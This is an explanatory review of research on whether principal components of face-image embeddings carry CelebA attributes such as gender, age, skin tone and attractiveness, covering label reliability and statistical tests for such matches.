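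### How reliable are the labels?

Wu and colleagues had two annotators independently label the same 1,000 CelebA images, and the annotators disagreed on Attractive for 377 of them. If both had said "yes" about half the time, they would have disagreed on about 500 by chance.

| Label | Disagreements in 1,000 images | Duplicate pairs with different CelebA labels, out of 5,068 | Inconsistency score |
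|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 377 | 482 | 0.193 |
| Pale_Skin | 237 | 144 | 0.308 |
| Heavy_Makeup | 181 | 249 | 0.103 |
| Young | 169 | 190 | 0.097 |
| Male | 23 | 12 | 0.005 |

The last two columns concern CelebA's own labels. Wu and colleagues searched the dataset for pairs of images showing the same photograph of a face, sometimes with a different crop or brightness, and checked whether the labels matched. The inconsistency score divides the number of mismatches by the number expected if the workers had assigned the same labels at random, so 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance.

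Park and He's accuracy in predicting Attractive is a second reason to think CelebA's workers were more consistent about attractiveness than the two annotators. Suppose the workers had agreed with one another on only 62.3% of faces, and let d be how far a face's chance of getting a "yes" lies from 50%. Averaged over the faces, two workers would agree with probability 0.5 + 2d², and the best possible model would be right with probability 0.5 + d. Agreement of 62.3% would therefore limit any model to about 75% accuracy, but Park and He reached 79% using only the other labels. The workers probably shared a narrower standard of attractiveness than the two annotators did. A component that follows Attractive in CelebA may therefore follow that standard and fit other people's judgements much less well.

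Pale_Skin is labelled less consistently than its 144 mismatches suggest, because so few images have the label. Among duplicate pairs with at least one image labelled pale, 45% have the label on only one image. Differences in brightness between the two copies may explain some of these mismatches.

Lu and Zhong (2024), in *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators*, used LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images, to label 1,000 CelebA images for all 40 attributes. Two human reviewers then checked every label on which the model and CelebA differed. The model's labels matched CelebA's on 986 images for Male and 591 for Attractive. The reviewers sided with CelebA on 298 of the 409 disputed Attractive labels.

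For Pale_Skin, the model's labels matched CelebA's on only 226 images, and the reviewers agreed with the model on 406 of the rest. Roughly 5% of CelebA images are labeled pale, so most of those 406 must be faces that the original workers marked "not pale" but the reviewers considered pale. The workers seem to have reserved the label for extreme cases, a stricter standard than the reviewers used.

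Labels for plainly visible attributes can be wrong too. Wu and colleagues checked at least 500 images for each value of the twelve labels on which their annotators agreed best. They rejected 43% of the "yes" labels for Bald and 57% for Goatee. For Male, they rejected only 4.2% of the "yes" labels and 0.18% of the "no" labels. Correcting the Male errors would change the share of men by less than two percentage points, so Male is the safest of the five labels to compare with a principal component.

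Estimates of label errors across the whole dataset are not much help in interpreting a principal component, because the errors are spread so unevenly over the labels. *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (Lingenfelter et al., 2022) estimated that at least a third of the images have one or more incorrect labels. With 40 labels per image, an error rate of 1% per label would produce that result if the errors were independent (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (Thyagarajan et al., 2023) used an automatic method and estimated that over 30,000 images, about 15%, have wrong labels.

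### Skin tone and skin colour

Since Pale_Skin is such a poor guide, two groups of researchers assessed skin in other ways.

*Fairness GAN* used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to describe how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. It runs from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. The scale originally had four types, all for white skin, and later gained types for brown and darker skin. Celebrity portraits don't show how a person tans, so the researchers judged by colour. They grouped types I to III (ivory, beige and light brown) separately from types IV to VI (medium, dark and very dark brown).

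Copying one hand-made label to all of a person's photographs stops the label from varying with the lighting, but if that label comes from a badly lit photograph, about twenty photographs can be mislabeled. Copying also relies on CelebA's identity labels. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) found different people mixed up in these identity labels, including Zoë Lister and Zoe Lister-Jones, who share one entry.

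*Fairness GAN* does not state how many people fell into each category, but its error rates for a classifier that predicts Attractive make it possible to work out some of the shares. If a is the share of a group with the Attractive label, the group's error rate is

e = (1 − a) × FPR + a × FNR

where FPR is the share of other faces that the classifier wrongly calls attractive and FNR is the share of Attractive faces that it misses. For darker-skinned people in the test images, e is 0.1846, FPR is 0.1186 and FNR is 0.3099, so a is about 0.345. The same calculation for lighter-skinned people gives 0.525. CelebA's workers therefore gave the Attractive label to about 35% of the photographs of darker-skinned people and 53% of those of lighter-skinned people.

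Gender could explain part of this gap, since the Attractive label is much rarer for men. But for gender to explain all of it, about 76% of the photographs of darker-skinned people would have to show men, compared with 39% of all test images.

Comparing the error rates for the two skin categories with the overall error rate also gives an estimate of each category's size. In *Fairness GAN*, the error rates of two of the three classifiers imply that about 16% of the test images show darker-skinned people, and those of the third imply 22%. The 16% estimate is more likely because it also fits the overall share of Attractive labels.

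Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, measured colour from the pixels instead of asking people to judge it. They used CIELAB, a colour system designed to match human perception. It has three numbers: lightness L*, from 0 for black to 100 for white; a*, from green to red; and b*, from blue to yellow. The hue angle

h* = arctan(b*/a*)

is small for reddish skin and large for yellowish skin. Skin with a* = 12 and b* = 18, for example, has a hue angle of 56°. Thong and colleagues called skin light if L* was above 60 and yellow if h* was above 55°.

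An older measure, the individual typology angle, combines lightness with b* and maps roughly onto Fitzpatrick types. Thong and colleagues avoided it because hue also depends on b*, so the two measures would overlap. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) treats lightness, the typology angle and hue as continuous values, so it needs no cut-off between light and dark.

Thong and colleagues measured 30,000 images from CelebAMask-HQ, a version of part of CelebA that marks which pixels are skin, and 70,000 from FFHQ, a separate collection of portraits:

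| Skin colour | CelebAMask-HQ | FFHQ |
|---|---|---|
| Light and red | 46.95% | 52.82% |
| Light and yellow | 27.48% | 13.44% |
| Dark and red | 19.28% | 29.06% |
| Dark and yellow | 6.29% | 4.68% |

About 74% of the CelebAMask-HQ images show light skin, and 66% show reddish skin. Dark, yellowish skin is the rarest combination, mostly because dark skin and yellowish skin are each in the minority. If the two were unrelated, 8.6% of the images would have both.

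The 26% with dark skin is higher than the 16% from *Fairness GAN*, but the two figures measure different things. A pale person in a dim room can count as dark in the pixel measurement, whereas a person's Fitzpatrick label stays the same from one photograph to the next. The supplement to *Beyond Skin Tone* reports that artificially changing the light on a face moved L* by up to 6 points while the hue stayed stable. A face with a lightness of 63 could therefore fall on either side of the cut-off, depending on the light. The pixel measurement is also slightly biased towards light skin, because it sorts the skin pixels into five clusters and uses only the three lightest so that beards and shadows don't count as skin.

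Most CelebA faces have light skin by the pixel measurement, but only about one in twenty is labelled Pale_Skin, so a "no" on that label mostly means ordinary light skin. Thong and colleagues also used a generative model to make faces look more "pale" as CelebA labels it. For one face, this raised the lightness from 44 to 60 and moved the hue from 70° to 78°, towards yellow. When they instead used a direction trained on measured lightness, the same face's lightness rose to 59 and its hue hardly changed. A component that correlates with Pale_Skin may therefore vary with hue as well as lightness.

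## What have component pictures of faces shown?

Researchers have found that leading components of face images correspond to gender, race and age, and some measured how well the components matched the labels. There is much less evidence for skin tone and attractiveness. One team saw skin darken along a component of pixel images that separates ethnic groups, and another saw the CelebA photographs labelled Attractive cluster on the first two components of an embedding. Both teams used true principal components but judged these matches by eye.

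### Gender, race and age in pixel images

Research on eigenfaces in the early 1990s suggested that the leading components are best for telling men from women, while later components are better for telling known faces from unknown ones. *Principal Component Analysis of Gender, Ethnicity, Age, and Identity of Face Images*, by Buchala, Davey and colleagues, credits the psychologist Alice O'Toole and her colleagues with the explanation that most faces share the features that indicate gender, whereas only a few share the features that identify a person.

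The variance of a yes-or-no feature, p(1 − p), where p is the share of pictures that have it, supports this. A feature found in 40% of the pictures contributes 0.24, while one found in a single picture out of 2,670 contributes about 0.0004 if it changes the picture by the same amount.

Buchala and colleagues tested the idea on 2,670 greyscale portraits from FERET, a standard collection for comparing face recognition systems. They aligned the faces by the eyes, cropped away most of the hair, and adjusted each picture so that all had roughly the same mix of dark and light pixels. The first 350 components accounted for 90% of the variance. To measure how well a component separated labelled groups, they divided the spread of the groups' average scores by the spread of scores within the groups.

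Gender, ethnicity and age each had a few components that stood out, all among the first 50. No component stood out for identity, though many of the first hundred each carried a little information about who the person was.

Buchala and colleagues also trained a classifier on the component scores. The last column gives the accuracy of always guessing the largest group, calculated from the group sizes.

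| Attribute | Best single component | Classifier using many components | Always naming the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3rd | 86.4% | 60.0% |
| Ethnicity (Caucasian, African, East Asian) | 6th | 81.7% | 72.0% |
| Age (20–39 or 50 and over) | 10th | 91.5% | 86.1% |

Age has the highest accuracy but the smallest gain over the simple rule. This comparison is a bit harsh on the classifier, which assigned each face to the group with the nearest average and so gave large groups no advantage.

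Buchala and colleagues varied the average face's score on a component from −6 to +6 standard deviations to see what the component contained. If the scores follow a bell curve, the most extreme of 2,670 faces lies only about 3.5 standard deviations from the mean, so the outermost pictures are caricatures. They still show the right pattern, because in pixel images a step of six standard deviations changes each pixel exactly three times as much as a step of two.

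On the third component, the feminine end had lighter skin and a darker forehead, while the masculine end had a longer nose and a darker area around the mouth. Buchala and colleagues attributed the darker forehead to hair falling over it in many of the women's portraits, and they thought cosmetics might explain the lighter skin. The fourth component, the second best for distinguishing gender, changed eyebrow thickness and added or removed a smile, and more of the women than the men in the collection were smiling.

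Hair had an even larger effect in less tightly cropped pictures. O'Toole and her colleagues found that their second component was the most useful for predicting gender, and it mostly showed whether the face had hair around it. Buchala and colleagues got the same result in an earlier study that kept the hair. A "gender component" can therefore be largely a hairstyle component, and cropping the pictures differently can make another component the most useful for gender.

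The third component was also the second-best match for age, but only because of the men. Young and old men had clearly different scores on it, while the scores of young and old women almost completely overlapped. A single figure for how well the component matches age would not show this difference between men and women.

The sixth component is the closest this study comes to skin tone. One end looked Caucasian, and the other looked African, with darker skin and a shorter, flatter nose. Buchala and colleagues measured how this component related to the ethnicity labels, but they only described the change in skin from the pictures. Skin also got lighter towards the feminine end of the third component and the older end of the tenth.

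Because the brightness adjustment gave every picture about the same average brightness, skin could get darker along a component only if something else in the picture got lighter. The sixth component therefore shows how dark the skin is relative to the rest of the picture, not how dark it is in absolute terms.

The fifteenth component ran from a smiling, African-looking face to an East Asian-looking one. Many of the people labelled African in this collection were smiling, but Buchala and colleagues knew of no psychological study that had found a general difference in smiling between ethnic groups. The component combined the ethnic difference with a coincidence in the photographs.

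### Race and gender in commercial face recognition

Companies that sell face recognition rarely show outsiders their embeddings. In *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020), Howard, Sirotin and colleagues instead decomposed similarity scores, which any customer can obtain.

Howard and colleagues used photographs of 333 volunteers from a test that the US Department of Homeland Security ran in 2018. Five commercial systems compared the photographs, and the researchers averaged about 72 scores for each pair of people. They then described each person by a list of 333 numbers, the person's average similarity to everyone in the test, including themselves. Two people who resemble the same others have similar lists. Principal component analysis finds the main patterns of resemblance in these lists, but it can't produce a face, so the researchers plotted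 each person's component score and compared the groups.

Their clustering index measures how much of a component's variance comes from differences between groups:

index = 1 − (variance within groups / total variance)

A component's clustering index is 0 if the groups have the same average score and 1 if everyone in a group has the same score. Howard and colleagues shuffled the group labels 500 times and called a component clustered if its index exceeded 99% of the shuffled results. About three of the 333 components would pass by chance.

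On average, 14 components passed. The first two passed in all five systems and together held between 12% and 27% of the variance. Across all components, differences between groups accounted for an average of 10% of the variance (range 6% to 14%). Howard and colleagues ran the same analysis on a commercial iris recognition system, where one component passed and group differences accounted for less than 2% of the variance. If the groups were the six combinations of gender and race (Black, White or other), random labels would give 5/332, or 1.5%, so the iris result would be close to chance.

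The 14 components that passed held 38% of the variance on average, and the rest held 62%. Differences between groups can make up at most 10 of those 38 percentage points. So even on the components that cluster people by race and gender, at least about three quarters of the variance comes from differences among people of the same race and gender. Calling the first component of such a system its "race component" would therefore misdescribe most of its variance.

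The 10% also depends on how well a system recognises people. Each list has one very high entry, the person's similarity to themselves, and these entries add variance that spreads almost evenly over all the components. If they lie ten standard deviations above the other scores, they add about 100 to a total variance of about 333, measured in units of the ordinary scores' variance. The demographic share then falls by nearly a quarter, even if the system compares different people exactly as before. A more accurate system could have a smaller demographic share for this reason alone.

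Of the studies that computed true components, the one by Howard and colleagues has the most careful measurement. It grouped volunteers by self-reported race and didn't measure skin tone, so any difference between a light-skinned and a dark-skinned volunteer who both identified as Black counted as variance within the group.

### Age in recognition embeddings

Kansy and colleagues had the embeddings, so they could draw the components as faces. For each recognition model, they trained a decoder on portraits from FFHQ. The decoder was a diffusion model, which generates a picture by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. They then moved the embeddings of two people along the first three components and decoded the result at each step.

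The first component appeared to follow age in the models Kansy and colleagues compared, which included FaceNet, ArcFace and AdaFace. The second and third components mixed several changes, and the researchers did not try to name them. They also did not correlate the first component with age, although FFHQ includes an estimated age for every portrait and they used those estimates elsewhere in the paper. The finding therefore rests on how two faces looked as their embeddings moved along the first component.

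Age appeared in the first component here but in the tenth for the FERET pixels. Recognition training could explain this, since it suppresses variation in lighting and expression, which can take up the leading components of pixel images. The mix of ages in each collection could also explain it. Buchala and colleagues' age groups start at 20, whereas ten consecutive FFHQ portraits that Kansy and colleagues describe have estimated ages from 7 to 68. Children's faces differ from adults' in shape as well as skin, so a collection with many children would have more age-related variance. Running both methods on the same portraits would separate the effect of the training from that of the collection.

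Some features in the pictures may also have come from the decoder. Kansy and colleagues saw glasses appear when they moved embeddings towards greater age, which they attributed to the FFHQ portraits used to train the decoder. They also report that the decoder sometimes produced a noticeably different person when the original belonged to a group with few portraits in the training data. Pictures of a component that changed skin tone could have the same problem, because the decoder would have been trained on fewer darker faces.

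Because the later components were hard to interpret, Kansy and colleagues switched to directions based on labels. For glasses, they subtracted the average embedding of people without glasses from the average embedding of people with them. For age, they compared the youngest tenth of the portraits with the oldest tenth. Moving along the age and gender directions changed the faces smoothly, so the embeddings contained information about gender even though none of the first three components showed it clearly.

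Plesh and colleagues found that the leading components changed different features, such as nose length and facial hair. But their blended pictures varied only one region of the face at a time, which limited how much age could vary.

*Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (2025) gives a broader result for CelebA without using components. It tested five recognition models on a subset of 1,965 people with about 30 photographs each. For a large majority of the 40 attributes, the tests rejected the hypothesis of no influence on the embeddings, at a significance level of 0.001. A small influence can be statistically significant in a large enough sample, so the result does not show which attributes should appear on a leading component.

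### Attractive, Male and Young on components of CelebA

Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022), in *Bias-inducing geometries*, provide the most direct example for CelebA. They wanted real data to compare with a mathematical model of how unfairness arises when a dataset contains two groups. They computed embeddings of 20,000 CelebA photographs with Xception, a network trained to recognise everyday objects in ImageNet. Then they applied principal component analysis to the embeddings and plotted the photographs by their scores on the first two components.

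The plot showed two overlapping clusters. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues coloured it by one CelebA attribute at a time and displayed six that matched the clusters well, including Attractive, Male and Young. They set these three aside as ethically questionable and used Wearing_Lipstick to define the groups in their experiments because it divided the photographs more evenly between the clusters.

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues' coloured plot shows a pattern for the Attractive label on true principal components of CelebA embeddings, but they did not report a correlation or the difference between the group means. They described the groups as hard to disentangle, which suited their purpose because their mathematical model assumes that the groups overlap.

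The plot can't show that the embedding contains attractiveness itself. If the two clusters were women and men, and the network had learned nothing else about the faces, the Attractive plot would still look clustered. In CelebA's training set, 68% of the images of women are labelled Attractive, compared with 28% of the images of men. The Lipstick plot would look even more clustered, because lipstick correlates with Male about twice as strongly as Attractive does.

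The choice of network also matters. Xception was not trained to ignore hair, clothing or background. Long hair or a jacket and tie might therefore be enough to separate most of the women from most of the men on the first two components. ArcFace embeddings of the same 20,000 photographs might produce different clusters.

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also warned that clusters in other datasets often have no interpretable connection with the attributes. They found good matches in CelebA, but they chose the six attributes they displayed because those attributes matched the clusters.

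*The pursuit of beauty* (2020) reports a more limited principal component analysis that deliberately avoided attractiveness. It used embeddings for a single label, "Mouth slightly open", chosen for convenience because recognising an open mouth takes no subjective judgement. The first component held 67.5% of the variance and the second only 4.1%. Photographs sorted by their first score went from closed mouths to open ones. Sorted photographs can therefore follow an attribute closely, but these embeddings were specific to that label, so it was likely to dominate them. In a general face embedding, an open mouth would be one source of variance among many, including gender and age.

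### Directions chosen by labels or by people

Some of the best-known pictures of bias in CelebA look just like component traversals, but the directions come from labels. Prabhu, Yap and colleagues (2019), in *Covering up bias in CelebA-like datasets with Markov blankets*, studied Glow, a generator that turns a face into a list of numbers and can turn the list back into the face. It had learned from CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 high-quality CelebA images. For each attribute, they computed the direction

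z = (mean list of "yes" images) − (mean list of "no" images)

and added it to a person's list one, three or five times. As they added more of the Attractive direction, faces of different genders and races turned into young, pale-skinned women with long blonde or red hair. Photographs of Barack Obama and Leonardo DiCaprio ended up close to white, blonde women.

CelebA's labels predict the change of gender fairly well. As before, about 23% of the faces labelled Attractive are labelled Male, compared with 62% of the other faces. If gender and everything else contribute separately to the list, the Attractive direction contains 0.62 − 0.23 = 0.39 of the average difference between a man and a woman. Adding the direction three times moves a man by 1.17 times that difference, slightly past the average woman, and adding it five times moves him by nearly twice the difference. The calculation uses the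 fact that the labels occur together and requires no assumption about what attractive people look like.

CelebA has no label for race, so nobody can repeat the calculation for the change in apparent race. Prabhu and colleagues suggested that Attractive, Blond_Hair and Pale_Skin often occur together. That may explain part of the change, but the correlation between Attractive and Pale_Skin is only about 0.1.

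Prabhu and colleagues also looked at other generators trained on CelebA. In GAIA, which combines an autoencoder with adversarial training, the directions for "big nose" and "big lips" also changed the apparent race of the face. In DNA-GAN, adding eyeglasses did the same. They judged these changes by eye and did not measure skin colour before and after.

Prabhu and colleagues found that the more strongly two attributes occurred together in the labels, the smaller the angle between their directions in Glow. The correlation between the strength of the link and the distance was −0.74. They read this as a sign that the way attributes occur together in the dataset had shaped Glow's internal space. But part of the correlation comes from the formula for the directions, which uses averages over the labelled photographs. If Heavy_Makeup and Wearing_Lipstick apply to nearly the same photographs, their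 averages and directions will be nearly the same, whatever the generator has learned.

They concluded that CelebA was the root cause because several generators showed similar problems. All of those generators were trained on CelebA or CelebA-HQ, so the comparison shows that the problem isn't specific to Glow. Showing that it comes from CelebA would also require a generator trained on a different dataset.

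Subtracting two averages gives a label-based direction for any label, even one assigned by tossing a coin. Pictures made from these directions therefore don't show that attractiveness or nose size is one of the main ways the embeddings vary. Principal component analysis could have failed to show either attribute among the first components, so a match there is more informative about the embeddings as a whole. Both methods have the weakness that they mix attributes that occur together.

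*Context Embedding Networks* (2017) describes a model that learned an embedding with four separate parts from the way crowd workers grouped CelebA photographs. One part separated the faces by gender and another ordered them by skin colour. The workers' names for their groups included both "Dark, Light, Tan" and "Indian, African, Asian", so the skin-colour part combined complexion with ancestry. The embedding reflects what people notice when they sort celebrity faces, and a recognition model trained without their groupings may not vary in the same way.

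### Maps with axes labelled "PC"

In May 2026, Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues released the largest collection of CelebA embeddings in *SEMASIA*. They ran about 140,000 CelebA photographs through 1,697 vision models and published the embeddings with all 40 attribute labels. They took each embedding from the layer just before the model's final task-specific part. The models come from a general image library, and many learned from ImageNet or from captioned pictures.

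Pandolfo and colleagues drew a map of the CelebA photographs using embeddings from one Apple model, each with 2,048 numbers. Faces close together on the map tended to share gender, age and hairstyle. They compared the map to eigenfaces, but they made it with UMAP, so its axes are not principal components. They judged the grouping from the map and gave no figure for how well it matched the labels. They do not describe the attributes Attractive or Pale_Skin.

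Pandolfo and colleagues' other plots are easier to misread. For photographs of animals, vehicles and clothes, they draw each dimension as a vertical axis with a label such as "PC 4" or "PC 6". "PC" usually stands for "principal component", but the captions show that these dimensions come from UMAP or t-SNE. One axis orders ships from small private boats to container ships. They acknowledge that such coordinates are not eigenvectors, but defend reading them as meaningful axes by noting that biologists do the same with UMAP plots of cells.

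They write that the groups on the face map reflect correlations in the learned embeddings "without implying any normative interpretation of sensitive attributes." A map on which men and women form separate groups doesn't show that the model ought to separate them, or that it treats either group badly.

Pandolfo and colleagues also cite true component analysis of image generators. In their summary, the leading directions inside such generators correspond to changes such as zoom, rotation, age and lighting. *GANSpace*, from 2020, is the principal-component example. Unlike later work on recognition embeddings, it needed no separate decoder, because the generator could turn its own components into images. But its components describe the faces that the generator produces, so an attribute that is rare in those faces will contribute little variance, even if the training photographs contained many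 examples.

Pandolfo and colleagues computed true principal components for images of everyday objects. They compared the first twenty between pairs of models given the same photographs but differing in one respect, such as architecture, training data or the size of the patches into which the model divides an image. In some pairs, the components did not clearly correspond, and differences in architecture caused the largest mismatch. If face embeddings behave the same way, a label such as "the third component is gender" that is correct for one model may be wrong for another. This is easy to check with the released CelebA embeddings, which cover the same faces and labels for every model.

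## How can one test whether a component carries an attribute?

Most of the matches between components and attributes described so far were judged by eye. To measure a match with skin tone, for example, researchers need each photograph's score on the component, a label or measured value for skin tone, and a statistic that compares the two across the photographs.

### Comparing scores with labels

The simplest such number is the correlation r between the scores and the label, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. If a share p of the photographs has the label, then

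r = d × √(p(1 − p))

where d is the difference between the group means in standard deviations of the score, as in the scatter plots. The correlation therefore depends on how common the label is. A difference of one standard deviation gives r ≈ 0.49 for Male, which applies to 42% of CelebA, but only 0.22 for Pale_Skin, which applies to about 5%. Even if the scores followed a bell curve and exactly the top 5% of faces had the Pale_Skin label, r would only be 0.47. Ranking attributes by r puts rare ones at a disadvantage, so it helps to report d as well.

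The squared correlation, r², is the share of the component's variance that the label accounts for. With two groups, it equals the clustering index that Howard and colleagues used. r² is easy to confuse with explained variance, which is the component's share of the total variance. If a component holds 5% of the total variance and correlates with Male at 0.6, the label accounts for 36% of the component's variance, and the other 64% comes from differences among men and among women. Differences between the two groups along this component make up only 0.05 × 0.36 = 1.8% of the total variance.

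### One component against all of them

A component can correlate with Male even if most of the information about gender lies elsewhere in the embedding. Researchers can check this with linear probes, which are classifiers that multiply each input number by a weight, add up the results and predict "yes" if the sum is above a threshold. They can train one probe on all the component scores and another on a single component, then compare the two probes' accuracy.

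Component scores are uncorrelated with one another, so their squared correlations with a label add up. A linear regression that predicts the label from all the scores explains a share

R² = r₁² + r₂² + r₃² + …

of the label's variance. A linear probe would need an R² of about 0.84 to match the 98.9% balanced accuracy of Terhörst and colleagues' non-linear classifier for Male on FaceNet, if the scores of men and women follow bell curves of the same shape. Under that assumption, the component with r = 0.6 compares with the rest as follows:

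| Scores given to the probe | Share of the label's variance explained | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All components | 0.84 | 99% |
| Only the component with r = 0.6 | 0.36 | 78% |
| All components except that one | 0.48 | 83% |

The component predicts gender fairly well on its own, but the other components together predict it better, so calling it "the gender component" would be misleading.

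Another measure is the angle θ between the component v and the probe's list of weights w:

cos θ = |v·w| / |w|

The numerator leaves out the sign because a component's sign is arbitrary. Two random directions in 512 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 0.04 and an angle of about 88°. A component at 75° to w would therefore be very unlikely by chance, but it would account for only 7% of the squared length of w.

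The angle also depends on how the probe was trained. Suppose two components have variances 9 and 1, and that men and women differ by 1.5 on the first and by 1 on the second. The line from the average woman to the average man is at 34° to the first component. The best linear probe divides each difference by the component's variance, so its weights are 1.5/9 and 1, and it is at 81° to the first component. The line describes how the groups differ, while the probe describes which scores are most useful for telling them apart, so a large angle to a probe doesn't show that a component lacks the attribute.

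### Allowing for chance

Fifty components and 40 attributes give 2,000 correlations. At the usual 5% level, about 100 of them would be significant even if the labels were unrelated to the embeddings, so anyone who searches all 2,000 will find some to report. A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by 2,000, which keeps the chance of even one false match at or below 5%.

But a statistically significant correlation can be tiny. With 20,000 photographs, any correlation above 1.96/√20,000 ≈ 0.014 passes an uncorrected 5% test. A label with that correlation accounts for 0.02% of the component's variance, too little to see in a picture.

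The calculation also treats the photographs as independent, although 20,000 CelebA photographs show only about 1,000 people. If each person has m photographs and a share ρ of the score's variance lies between people, then for a label such as Male, which stays the same in all of a person's photographs, N photographs are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.6, 20,000 photographs are worth about 1,600. This raises the smallest significant correlation considerably:

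| Test | Treating photographs as independent | Allowing for 20 photographs per person |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 0.014 | 0.05 |
| 2,000 comparisons | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Shuffling the labels gives a threshold without these formulas. The researcher gives each person's complete set of labels to another person with the same number of photographs, leaving the embeddings in place, then recomputes all 2,000 correlations and records the largest absolute value. After 1,000 rounds, an original correlation is significant if its absolute value exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima. Moving all 40 labels together preserves the associations between them, such as the one between Male and Wearing_Lipstick. Shuffling the labels photograph by photograph would break up each person's set and make the threshold too low.

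Training and test data must also contain different people. Suppose we toss a coin for each of 1,000 people and use the result as a label. If each person is represented by their average embedding in 512 dimensions, a flat boundary can perfectly separate the two groups about four times out of five. Because photographs of the same person have similar embeddings, a probe trained on some photographs of these people could score far above 50% on their other photographs, but it would score about 50% on photographs of new people.

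Choosing the component also uses the labels. A researcher who picks the component most correlated with the attribute will tend to overestimate that correlation, so it is better to choose the component using half the people and measure the correlation on the other half.

### The image association test and untrained networks

Shuffling shows whether a match is due to chance, but not whether the network learned it. A good test of that is to repeat the analysis with an untrained network, whose weights are random. Sirotkin and two colleagues did this with the image embedding association test and found apparent social biases in untrained networks.

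Ryan Steed and Aylin Caliskan introduced the test in 2021. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which measures how quickly people pair concepts such as "flower" and "pleasant". The image version uses similarity between embeddings instead of reaction time. It takes two sets of images for the groups, X and Y, and two for the attributes, A and B. To test for an association with skin tone, X could be pictures of light skin, Y pictures of dark skin, A pleasant images and B unpleasant ones. For each image t in X or Y, the test computes

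s(t) = mean cos(t, a) − mean cos(t, b)

where a runs over the images in A and b over those in B. A positive value means that t is closer to the pleasant images. The effect size is

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over both)

To get a p-value, the test shuffles the images between X and Y up to 10,000 times and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the original.

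The test is closely related to a component score. If all the embeddings have length 1, s(t) is the position of t along the line from the average of B to the average of A. Unlike a principal component, this direction comes from labelled images, but d has the same meaning for both.

According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the original 15 tests use only about 200 images, which come from the psychological test, Google Image Search and CIFAR-100, a collection of small object pictures. Some concepts have as few as three images. Six images can be split into two sets of three in only 20 ways, so a test comparing two such concepts can't produce a p-value below 0.05, however strong the association is.

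*A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo, 2022) applied 39 versions of the test to networks with the ResNet-50 architecture. Eleven were trained on ImageNet without its labels, and one with them. In the last layer, a network trained to recognise how an image had been rotated showed no associations at the 1% level. Networks trained by contrastive learning, which gives altered copies of an image similar embeddings, showed between 8 and 12. Chance alone would produce about 0.4 in 39 tests.

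The untrained networks showed 13 social biases, which they could not have learned from training images, so Sirotkin and colleagues suspected the test images. They randomly rearranged the pixels within each group image, which destroyed the faces and objects but kept the mix of dark and light pixels, and left the attribute images unchanged. Eleven of the 13 biases remained. They pointed out that the pleasant images and the pictures of light skin contain brighter pixels, while the unpleasant images and the pictures of dark skin contain darker ones. An untrained network still computes weighted sums of pixel values, so images of similar brightness can have similar embeddings.

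In the last layer of the untrained networks, the association between light skin and pleasant images had an effect size of 1.4, and it was still 1.0 after the pixels were rearranged. None of the twelve trained networks showed a significant association in that layer. If Sirotkin and colleagues had tested only an untrained network, they might have concluded that it had a strong skin-tone bias.

A component that follows skin tone needs the same comparison. A researcher can run the same photographs through several untrained networks with the same architecture and compute the same number of components for each. Suppose the strongest correlation between any of the trained network's components and measured skin lightness is 0.5. If the untrained networks also reach 0.5, the correlation is not evidence that the network learned about skin during training. If they reach only 0.2, training has probably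 strengthened the correlation. In both cases the trained embedding encodes lightness, since one can read it from the component scores.

A second control is to rearrange the pixels of every photograph. If a component's scores predict Pale_Skin just as well from the scrambled photographs, the component may reflect overall brightness, including that of the background. Results can also vary between layers. Sirotkin and colleagues found that the first layers of the trained networks shared many associations related to skin tone and weight, which they also attributed to brightness, and that the networks differed more in their later layers. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) points out that the best layer to test depends on the model and its training.

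### What probes and distances find in trained networks

*Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (Krug and Stober, 2025) shows how hard it can be to interpret a probe without a shuffled-label control. Krug and Stober studied three networks trained on ImageNet (VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionV3) using portraits from FairFace, a dataset designed to balance race, age and gender. Combining seven race categories, nine age ranges and two genders gave 126 groups, such as "White, 20–29, Female". At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict each image's group, using up to 128 images per group, with 10% held out for testing.

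In the middle layers of ResNet50 and InceptionV3, the probes were very accurate on the training images but did poorly on the test images. Krug and Stober concluded that the networks encode biases, but not generally enough for a linear probe to separate the groups reliably. The high training accuracy is weak evidence that the networks encode biases. In the ResNet50 layer they examined most closely, the probe received about 100,000 numbers per image but had at most about 14,500 training images, and a linear classifier with that many inputs can fit almost any labels, even shuffled ones. The test accuracy is more informative, but even a low one could be well above chance, because random guessing among 126 groups would be right only 0.8% of the time.

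Krug and Stober also averaged the networks' activations for each group and displayed the averages as coloured maps. Age made the largest difference in all three networks. Gender differences appeared mainly between ages 10 and 59, which Krug and Stober thought plausible because hairstyles, make-up and facial hair differ more at those ages. The oldest groups stood out, but this may partly be noise. FairFace has only 842 training images of people over 70, about 60 for each combination of race and gender, while the largest groups had 640 images each. An average of 60 images has about 3.3 times as much random variation as an average of 640. But noise doesn't explain why neighbouring age groups looked alike, so the maps still support the finding about age.

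*Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* avoids the problem of repeated people in CelebA by using at most one photograph per person for each value of an attribute. The researchers compare distances between photographs with the same label to distances between photographs with different labels. If an attribute such as Eyeglasses had no effect on the embeddings, the two sets of distances would have the same distribution. They measure the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

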